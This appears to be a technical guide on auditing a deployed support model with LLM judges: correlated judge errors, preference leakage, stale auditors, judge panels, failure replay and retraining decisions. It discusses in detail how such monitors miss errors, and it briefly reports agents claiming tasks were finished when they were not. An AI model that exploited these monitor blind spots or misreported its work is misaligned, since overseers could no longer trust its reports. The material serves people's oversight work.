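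A reference answer can help or hurt the judge. On questions with a single right answer, a judge that saw the reference answer scored 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for a judge that saw the source material. But on news summaries, showing the judge one good summary alongside the article lowered its score from 76.9% to 61.8%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge was penalising correct sentences that the reference summary left out. The shop could reasonably give the judge a stored answer to "How long do I have to return this?", but not a sample reply to an open-ended complaint.

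The auditor doesn't need to read everything. In one test, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as with the full text, with slightly more false complaints. Reading less could make an investigating audit cheaper, since two thirds of its cost comes from reading 40,000 tokens of logs and tool results. Long inputs also limited the benefit of evidence. On summaries of long documents, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

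### Acting on a blind auditor's verdicts

Bad verdicts do more damage when a system acts on them automatically. Kumar et al. collected 1,080 responses from two small models and had each model revise its own responses after feedback. A program checked 1,664 requirements, such as length or required keywords, and the responses met 84% of them before revision.

| Feedback | Requirements passing after one revision |
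|---|---|
| Blind judge | 70% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Informed judge | 88% |
| A program's exact list of failures | 90% |

The blind judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. They broke 185 of these because the judge had wrongly flagged them, and 146 as side effects of other edits. In a smaller run with three rounds of feedback, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 68.3%.

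This was an extreme test, because the blind judge hadn't seen the instructions. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if those were in a system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the pass rate by 8 points, whereas asking for a revision without feedback raised it by 5.9. On question answering, feedback from a judge without the source did about as much harm as that request. On arithmetic, the request alone did the most harm, cutting correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Giving the judge the evidence didn't guarantee a benefit there either. Feedback from an informed Gemini judge lowered the arithmetic score by 2 points, while feedback from an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 5.7.

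Kumar and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the complaints matters more than their number. That fits their results, but only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, so the conclusion may not always hold.

False complaints can also do harm in training. In an experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026), a judge wrongly rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, and the loss didn't show in its overall accuracy and refusal rates.

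### Logs and executed results

When the auditor lacks evidence, the remedy is to let it check what happened instead of relying on the student's account. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) did this with agents that install and configure software. The agents often declared a job finished when the program was still showing its setup screen or contained placeholder data. A separate auditing agent therefore checked screenshots, logs and output files. In later tests of other agents, the grader also received facts that the agents couldn't see, such as the true location of a tumour in a medical scan.

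For the shop, that means an investigating audit with access to the payment log. But some evidence doesn't exist yet on the night of the audit. On a Tuesday, the student may promise delivery by Friday, and no log can show that evening whether the parcel will arrive in time. No auditor, however capable, can catch such an error that night, but the shop could audit part of its sample again a month later, when deliveries, returns and disputed payments have come in.

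### Errors that both models make

Suppose the shop runs a comparison audit on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer can still return a lamp. The student is wrong on 8% of them and the auditor on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, of the questions. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

(8 − 0.4) + (5 − 0.4) = 12.2%

Now suppose both are wrong on 4% of the questions. They then disagree on only (8 − 4) + (5 − 4), or 5%. The operator sees far less disagreement, but the student is still wrong on 8% of the questions, and the audit now misses half of those errors.

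Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of questions on which both models are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

For the shop's two models, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Student's errors that disagreement exposes |
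|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 12.2% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 9.2% | 77% |
| 0.39 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 66% |
| 0.61 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 50% |

The two middle rows are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 among 15 open models judging false claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

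An operator might also use the agreement rate to estimate the student's accuracy. In this example, the student's true accuracy is 92%, but the estimate would be 87.8% with independent errors and 95% with the 4% overlap. On yes-or-no questions, agreement overstates the student's accuracy when the overlap exceeds half the auditor's error rate, or 2.5% here.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found such overstatement in practice in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were generally too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. A student is normally less accurate than its auditor, so an operator should expect the audit to overstate the student's accuracy.

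Kim and colleagues also found that, across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

### Measuring similarity

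Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy explains:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the chance that both models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected of two unrelated models. For questions with k options, it is

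c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If the shop's student and auditor always answer with full confidence, these are just their accuracies, so c_exp is 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05, or 87.8%. With independent errors, κ is 0. With the 4% overlap, it is 0.59.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing a solution. Scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models are more similar to good judges. But after controlling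 for accuracy, they still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. Neither study shows why, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity itself causes the higher scores. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

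A better auditor still helps with shared errors, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the auditor is. An auditor that is wrong on 1% of the questions can miss at most an eighth of the student's errors, even if the student also gets all of those questions wrong. The trend towards similar mistakes means this benefit may be smaller than the auditor's accuracy suggests.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They give both models two opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have made an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. But it misses consistent errors. If both models wrongly treat the return window as 30 days, they will accept "she can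 return it after 20 days" and reject the opposite, so the check will not detect the error.

### Students related to their auditor

Many companies train a student on the outputs of a strong model and then use the same model to grade it. This can produce preference leakage, in which the auditor inflates the student's scores because the student learned from a related model.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, which gave three students that differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students against each other in pairs on two sets of test questions.

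Write W_ij for the share of comparisons that student i wins according to judge j, where judge i is the student's own teacher. The leakage score for a pair is

½ · [ (W_ii − A_i)/A_i + (W_jj − A_j)/A_j ], with A_i = (W_ii + W_ij)/2 and A_j = (W_jj + W_ji)/2

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge would give that student 40%, then both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero. The averages over the two test sets were:

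| Teachers that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-4o and Llama may simply have had similar preferences.

In each of three model families, the effect was strongest in the smallest version, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly pick up surface features that recur in the training data, such as formatting. This is a problem for companies that choose a small student to save money.

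Surface features seem to explain part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier picked the right student out of the three 82% of the time. A team therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the auditor whether an answer looks familiar.

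The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. For the shop, that would put grades for tone and helpfulness at greater risk than checks on refund amounts. It was also weaker when teacher and judge were less closely related:

- Using the same model for both gave a score of 23.6%.
- Using other models from the same series, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge a student of Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave 8.9%.
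- Using models from an older series by the same company gave 2.8%.

Using a more capable model from the same series therefore reduces the bias without removing it. Mixing in other training data also helps, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold, since the score rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the data.

They also tried to correct the judge's bias. They used pairs of answers that people had already compared to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student than wrongly rejected one. The gap was initially 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they told the judge to avoid the bias, 18.7 when they paraphrased the answers, and 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Calibration on separate examples reduced the gap much more, to 7.3.

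The simplest remedy is to use unrelated models as teacher and auditor. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and an independent one for evaluation, but notes that it can't guarantee their pre-training data was separate. Developers rarely publish their models' training data, so the shop's student may have learned from the auditor's outputs before the shop trained it. Auditor scores used as rewards can also pass on hidden traits, according to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

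### Auditors that are out of date

An auditor's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that had changed after their cutoff. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, and its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers. The models rarely expressed doubt. If the shop sells abroad and a customs rule changes, an auditor that relies on memory could pass answers that follow the old rule and fail answers that follow the new one.

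Kumar et al. also found that a judge without the source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and grade against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording. With the source, the judge flagged 15%.

An operator can't rely on the cutoff date a model gives. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that some models report a date that is too early while inventing events from long after their training ended, and that several have more than one partial cutoff. It is safer to give the auditor the current rule, with its date, for every answer that depends on a rule. The auditor can still miss changes that nobody at the shop has written down.

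Age causes a different problem for auditors trained specifically for grading. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to choose the correct answer from two candidates for each mathematics problem. They trained some of the judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

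Judges trained on the older answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer ones. This drop alone doesn't show that their training was out of date, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. It is better to compare differently trained judges on the same newer answers, where those trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate. The gain was at most 2 points when the judges learned only by imitating good verdicts, and at least 4 when the training also contrasted good verdicts with bad ones.

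Retraining from scratch wasn't always necessary. When Singh and colleagues continued to train the old judges on new answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on the new answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

This matters for the shop if it trains its own auditor, because every retrained student produces a new kind of answer. The anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem, since the auditor would keep scoring the old answers as before. The shop would have to add answers from each new student to the auditor's training and test data. The result doesn't directly apply to a general model that the shop prompts but doesn't train.

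### An auditor from another family

An auditor from a different developer protects well against preference leakage but only weakly against shared errors. Gorbett et al. compared pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

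The auditor's accuracy matters too. In the shop's example, the error correlation is 0.36, and the student and the auditor are both wrong on 2.5% of questions. An equally accurate auditor from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 1.9%. But if the new auditor is wrong on 7% of questions instead of 5%, the share rises to 2.4%, and the shop also gets more false alarms. The shop should choose another family to avoid leakage, but only if the new auditor is about as accurate on the shop's own traffic.

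### Panels of judges

Asking several models and taking a vote seems like a natural way to cancel out their individual mistakes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions, each with labels from 100 people. To express how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)·φ]

where n is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/φ, or 2.6.

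The panel was right on 72.0% of the first set, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

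Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a legal exam with definite answers. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

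A panel's disagreements are more useful than its votes. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and when they were split, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Sending every split decision to a person would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, missing only those that all nine judges shared, but people would have had to review 68% of the questions.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) builds on this idea with a monitoring system that calls in a human when small judges disagree. There is little evidence for it so far. The four judges matched the human annotations only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time on 49 cases, and Dussert leaves it to future work to test whether their disagreement is informative. For most operators, a second judge whose disagreements go to a reviewer is probably a better use of money than a large panel.

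### Tools and human labels

Besides supplying missing evidence, tools can make up for outdated knowledge. An auditor that looks up the return window can check the reply against the current rule, even if both models learned the old one or the rule changed after the auditor's training. But tools don't remove a preference for a familiar style, and they can't establish whether a reply was clear or kind. They also don't correct errors in the records. If the help page still gives the old window, an auditor that consults it will approve the wrong answer.

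People also have to check a random sample of the answers that the auditor passed. In the yes-or-no example, if the two models are both wrong on 4% of questions, about 4.2% of the answers on which they agree are wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 of these answers at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. If the models' errors were independent, the same check would usually find none. A few hours of work can therefore show whether the models often make the same errors.

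A small random sample will still miss rare errors, so people should also check more answers from the kinds of traffic where a mistake would do the most harm. These reviewers need the same evidence as the auditor, since a person who reads only the chat will also believe a false message from the student model that a refund was sent.

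## When should an alarm lead to retraining?

An alarm shows that measured quality has fallen, but retraining the student model fixes only some of the possible causes. Suppose the audit puts the online shop's failure rate at 8%, up from 6%, and the rise is too large to be noise. Several things could have gone wrong:

| Cause | Example at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | The student can't handle the Portuguese messages that now arrive every day | Restore the previous student if a recent update caused the fall; otherwise retrain |
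| The prompt or policy text | An engineer cut the line about damaged goods | Restore or correct the text |
| A tool or retrieval source | The search tool returns last year's help page | Repair the tool or the page |
| The serving software | One group of servers runs a faulty build | Move traffic to other servers and restore the old build |
| The auditor | A new version rejects short replies | Restore the old version and rescore recent answers |
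| A passing burst of odd traffic | A popular video brings thousands of strange questions about one lamp | Send those requests to staff and wait |

Retraining for the wrong cause can add a new fault. If the shop trained the student to ignore help pages because the search tool had returned an old one, the student would still ignore them after an engineer repaired the tool.

### Rerunning a failure with one thing changed

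In controlled replay, the shop reruns failed requests and changes one component at a time, such as the prompt, the student's version or a retrieved page. It also has to rerun them with nothing changed, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose 100 requests failed. If 45 of them fail again with nothing changed and 40 fail with last week's prompt, the prompt made little difference. If only 5 fail once the shop supplies the current help page, the search tool is the likely cause.

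The auditor's explanation of what went wrong is quick to get and can suggest which component to change first, but it may not identify the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the record of a failed run can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show why operators should compare a replay with the original run. They saved 24 states of a program whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.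 Operators usually can't control a hosted model's randomness this closely, so they have to compare failure rates over repeated runs.

When the shop tests a change to one component, it should keep the others as they were. An ordinary rerun calls the live tools, which may return different results if staff have since refunded the order. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, then runs one chosen part live and takes the rest from the record. In one of the paper's six test incidents, an agent read a request to trade about $1,000 as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay fed the recorded model call to a corrected trading tool, which blocked the order. A test that also took the tool's result from the record couldn't detect the correction, because the new tool never ran. All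 six incidents used simulated models, so they don't show how well the method works with a real model's varying answers.

Replay can test a repair as well as a diagnosis. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reruns agents on recorded tool responses after inserting a fault into one of them. After timeouts, retrying the call raised the weakest agent's success rate from as little as 30% to 100%. When the fault was out-of-date data, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy was tried. A retry would do equally little for a search tool that keeps giving the old return window.

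Changing one component at a time can miss faults that occur only when two components go wrong together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method based on Shapley values, which average a component's effect over combinations of the other components. The method has worked on synthetic examples with known causes. *DAAF* (2026) instead learns from earlier interventions to predict which component to replace, without a new replay for each failure. On unseen telecom tasks, it repaired 63% of failures but broke 3% of the tasks that had worked, so automatic repairs still seem to need some human review.

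### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a decline in its Claude models in August and early September 2025 that came entirely from the infrastructure around them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
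- On 25 August, a faulty configuration on some servers began to give high probabilities to words that should rarely appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden compiler fault. The software sometimes discarded the most probable word, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

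User reports led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August, and specific examples helped it separate the faults. For the compiler problem, engineers isolated a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips but correct ones on an ordinary processor. Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the other two changes and replaced the faulty approximate calculation with an exact one. Retraining would have cost far more and would not have fixed the router, the configuration or the compiler.

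A fault like the first one, which affects 0.8% of requests, would barely change the shop's overall failure rate. If the shop logs which server and software version produced each answer, it can treat each server group as a slice and audit it separately.

Prompts can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to write less. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop. They then restored the earlier prompt.

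### Retraining by the calendar

Once an operator has ruled out other causes, it still has to decide when an update is worthwhile. The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a system at Meta that predicts how fast a training job would run on each available type of hardware. Meta trains a new version every night on the last 30 days of jobs, about 750,000 attempts. Across 30 nightly versions, a median of 77.0% of predictions for the following day were within 20% of the measured speed, with a range of 73.5% to 80.6%.

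This schedule is workable because LEAP gets the measured speed of about 25,000 job attempts a day, so it doesn't train on its own guesses or on a judge's opinions. Its mistakes also do fairly little harm, because a job on the wrong hardware still finishes. The shop gets only 1,000 audits a day, of which about 80 would concern wrong answers, and some of the auditor's verdicts are mistaken. If the shop retrained nightly, it would have far less to learn from than LEAP does, and it would have to test a new release every morning.

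Even with a large amount of data, LEAP predicts poorly for unfamiliar jobs. When Askari and colleagues removed one family of models from the training data, accuracy on that family fell by 50 points. They also found that an earlier evaluation, which used days from the training window, had overstated accuracy by more than 20 points. A nightly schedule therefore needs test data from after the training period.

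### Retraining after drift or a loss of quality

An operator can also retrain when the inputs drift or when measured quality falls, but input drift alone is a poor reason. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined a set of card transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had shifted, yet accuracy had not consistently fallen.

Dasari then compared a fixed schedule with two policies that reacted to errors. One retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and the other when a change detector called ADWIN found a shift in the errors. Each could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and every new model took time to train and deploy. For a simple classifier that stayed frozen between retrainings, average accuracy after a change in the synthetic data was:

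| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Change detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule also performed best on two real datasets. The error threshold used up most of its retraining budget before the change happened, while the detector often missed gradual changes. The error threshold's advantage under recurring change could have been due to chance.

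However, the threshold policy was a weak baseline. Its threshold was 27%, only about 3 points above the usual error rate, and it averaged 200 predictions at a time. Such an average has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would often push it over the threshold. The result is therefore stronger evidence against noisy triggers than against measuring quality. An e-process would have prevented most of the false alarms.

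When the classifier also learned a little from every labelled item, none of the policies did noticeably better than never retraining. Learning this way requires a correct label immediately after each prediction, which the shop doesn't have. Long training times also limit how often any policy can retrain. When updates took 520 steps but were scheduled every 500, every second update had to be skipped.

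### Does waiting cost more than updating?

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, points out that an alarm tests whether a result is surprising, whereas the operator needs to know whether acting is worth the cost. Katz's rule is to retrain when

P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary update / cost of leaving an outdated model in place

If an update costs $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day, retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If there is only a 50% chance that anything has changed, the threshold rises to four days.

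For the shop, it helps to include the chance that retraining fails. The shop should retrain when

P · r · L · D > C + h · H

where P is the probability that the student's weights are the cause and that the problem will last, r the share of the extra errors that retraining would remove, L the daily loss, and D the number of days the new student would serve before the next scheduled update. C is the cost of the update, h the chance that it makes the student worse, and H the damage before the shop restores the old one.

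The rise from 6% to 8% adds 2,000 bad answers a day. At $0.50 each, they make L $1,000. With P at 60% and r at 80%, retraining would save an expected $480 a day. If the update costs $3,000 and has a 10% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, the right-hand side is $3,500. The shop should retrain now if the next scheduled update is 20 days away, because the expected saving is $9,600, but should wait if it is 5 days away, because the saving is only $2,400.

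Controlled replay can change that decision. If it raises P to 95%, the saving over 5 days rises to $3,800, which just covers the cost of retraining. If it shows that the search tool is at fault, P falls to nearly zero and retraining isn't worth its cost over any number of days.

The inputs are rough guesses, so Katz recommends halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes. The decision to retrain with 20 days left stays the same, but the one with 5 days left changes. Katz also suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data. If it clearly beats the deployed model, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the data or the pipeline may be faulty.

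A learned policy could replace some of these guesses. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a cautious policy that learned from past decisions when to retrain beat simpler rules, including a fixed schedule with about as many updates, even when labels arrived late.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called RAR that can retrain the model, alert a person while keeping the current model, or restore the old model if a new one does badly.

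RAR retrains only if a detector reports drift, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount (5 points in the main experiments). If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it sends an alert instead.

Broken data can look like drift, so RAR checks inputs for missing values, features stuck at one value, and unusual averages, spreads or jumps. It keeps suspect items out of the drift detector, though the model still has to answer them. If corruption persists while a new model is on trial, RAR discards that model and blocks retraining until 200 items in a row are clean or a time limit passes.

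The trial is a two-stage canary release, in which a new model starts with a small share of the traffic. It first answers 20% of requests until 300 of its answers have labels. It then answers everything until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background. RAR restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate or does worse than always guessing the most common answer. To replace the old model permanently, the new one also has to pass a lenient form of McNemar's paired test:

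z = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / √(n₀₁ + n₁₀) ≥ 1

Here n₀₁ counts the items that only the new model got right, and n₁₀ those that only the old model got right.

Labels arrived 800 items late in the main experiments, so RAR calculates accuracy only up to the latest labelled item, but it checks for corrupted inputs immediately. Waiting for labels makes the full retraining cycle slow. Collecting the training data takes about 2,690 items, the first trial stage 2,300 and the second 1,400, for a total of about 6,390. If the data change again during this cycle, the new model may be out of date before it takes over.

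Sadeghian and colleagues ran RAR on 13 streams of tabular data. Eight were public datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays, insect sensors and forest types, and five were modified versions with artificial drift or corruption. They compared it with six other policies, including one that retrained every 2,700 items. Each policy scored a point per correct prediction and lost points for its actions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

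When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, the results per 100 predictions included:

| Data | Always retrain | Retrain when a detector fires | RAR | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 73.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Forest types | 67.5 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 54.6 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 48.3 |
| Insects, recurring changes | 54.3 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 17.4 |
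| Flight delays, subtle corruption | 60.2 | 60.7 | 55.9 | 54.1 |

Always retraining beat RAR on 12 of the 13 streams at this penalty for each retraining, but the penalty is unrealistically low and barely discourages constant updates. On the other stream, a set of poker hands with almost no drift, RAR correctly never retrained. At higher penalties, RAR beat always retraining, detector-triggered retraining and never retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. For forest types, the penalty had to equal between 146 and 1,706 wrong predictions.

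In the shop's example, an update costs as much as about 7,000 bad answers. That is higher than all four ranges, but those streams contained at most 581,000 items, fewer than the shop handles in a week, so the shop can't use these ranges to choose a policy.

A policy with a rule similar to Katz's assigned each retraining a penalty, measured in wrong predictions. It multiplied the drop in accuracy by the number of predictions expected before the next drift alarm, and retrained if the result exceeded the penalty. This policy beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when the penalty was at most 10, but RAR led on five streams when it was 100. With a penalty of 1,000, the policy almost stopped retraining on forest types, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. Such a policy can lose its advantage if it poorly estimates how long an update will remain useful.

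The corruption test covered the kind of fault RAR was mainly designed to handle. The corruption was subtle enough to pass the input checks, and the canary was supposed to catch models trained on it. RAR rolled back some new models but still made far fewer correct predictions than the policies that retrained freely. Retraining may have helped models adapt to the altered inputs, because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream and the labels stayed correct. A temporary fault could have produced a different result.

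Blocking retraining until the data were clean helped on one stream, which the researchers built after an earlier test had failed to test this feature. In all 30 runs, RAR resumed retraining in time for a real change, while a version with a fixed waiting period was still blocked. RAR's accuracy was 4.5 points higher, but both versions would have been blocked if the change had come 200 items earlier.

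Removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining was cheap. One likely reason is that 600 labelled items are too few to reliably detect a modest improvement. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of items, a new model that is truly 2 points better would fail the paired test almost half the time.

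## How do audited errors become training data?

Once the online shop decides to retrain, it has to turn the auditor's verdicts into a signal that changes the student's weights. The auditor can supply anything from a single number to a probability for every word. Take the customer who asked to return her lamp after 20 days and got the answer "yes, you have 30 days":

| Signal | What the auditor supplies |
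|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 |
| Preference | Another reply, which declines the return, is better |
| Corrected answer | "Our return window is 14 days, so we can't take the lamp back" |
| Token probabilities | A 1% chance for "30" at the point where the student wrote it, and a figure for every other word |

Signals further down the table carry more information about each mistake but demand more of the auditor.

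### Scores and preferences

To use the score as a reward, the shop has the student answer the same request several times, and the auditor scores each answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, then adjusts the student to increase, in simplified form,

Σ A_i · ln π(y_i | x), with A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the student gives to answer y_i for request x, r_i is the answer's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers pass, each of them gets an advantage A of +1.73 and each of the six failures gets −0.58.

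GRPO needs only an auditor that can grade the student's new attempts, not a correct answer. At the shop's price of 4 cents a grade, grading eight attempts at each of 80 failed requests costs about $26. But, as in self-training, the student learns nothing from a request if all eight attempts repeat the same wrong answer. The score also applies to the whole answer, so one wrong date makes the polite words around it less likely too.

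The auditor can instead pick the better of two answers. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimises

ln(1 + e^{−βm}), with m = ln[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π₀ is the student before training. The parameter β sets how strongly the loss responds to m. The shop needs only stored pairs of answers, such as a logged reply and a better one.

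This loss can fall even when the student becomes less likely to give the right answer, because it depends only on how that answer's probability changes relative to the wrong one's. Suppose training makes the right answer half as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The lost probability goes to replies that nobody has compared.

### Corrected answers

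If the auditor or a person writes the right reply, y*, the student can learn to imitate it by minimising

−Σ ln π(y*_t | x, y*_{<t})

where y*_t is the reply's token at position t and y*_{<t} everything before it. This works with any auditor that returns text, and it can teach a reply that the student would never have produced. But the correction has to be right. About 30% of the answers that the shop's auditor fails are actually correct, so someone should check them against the policy before they enter the training set.

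Contracts can also rule this out. Commercial providers often forbid customers to train competing models on the provider's outputs, which include corrected answers and may include scores and preferences. Whether a support assistant competes with the provider depends on the contract's wording, so the shop should settle this before it collects any data, or use a teacher whose licence permits training.

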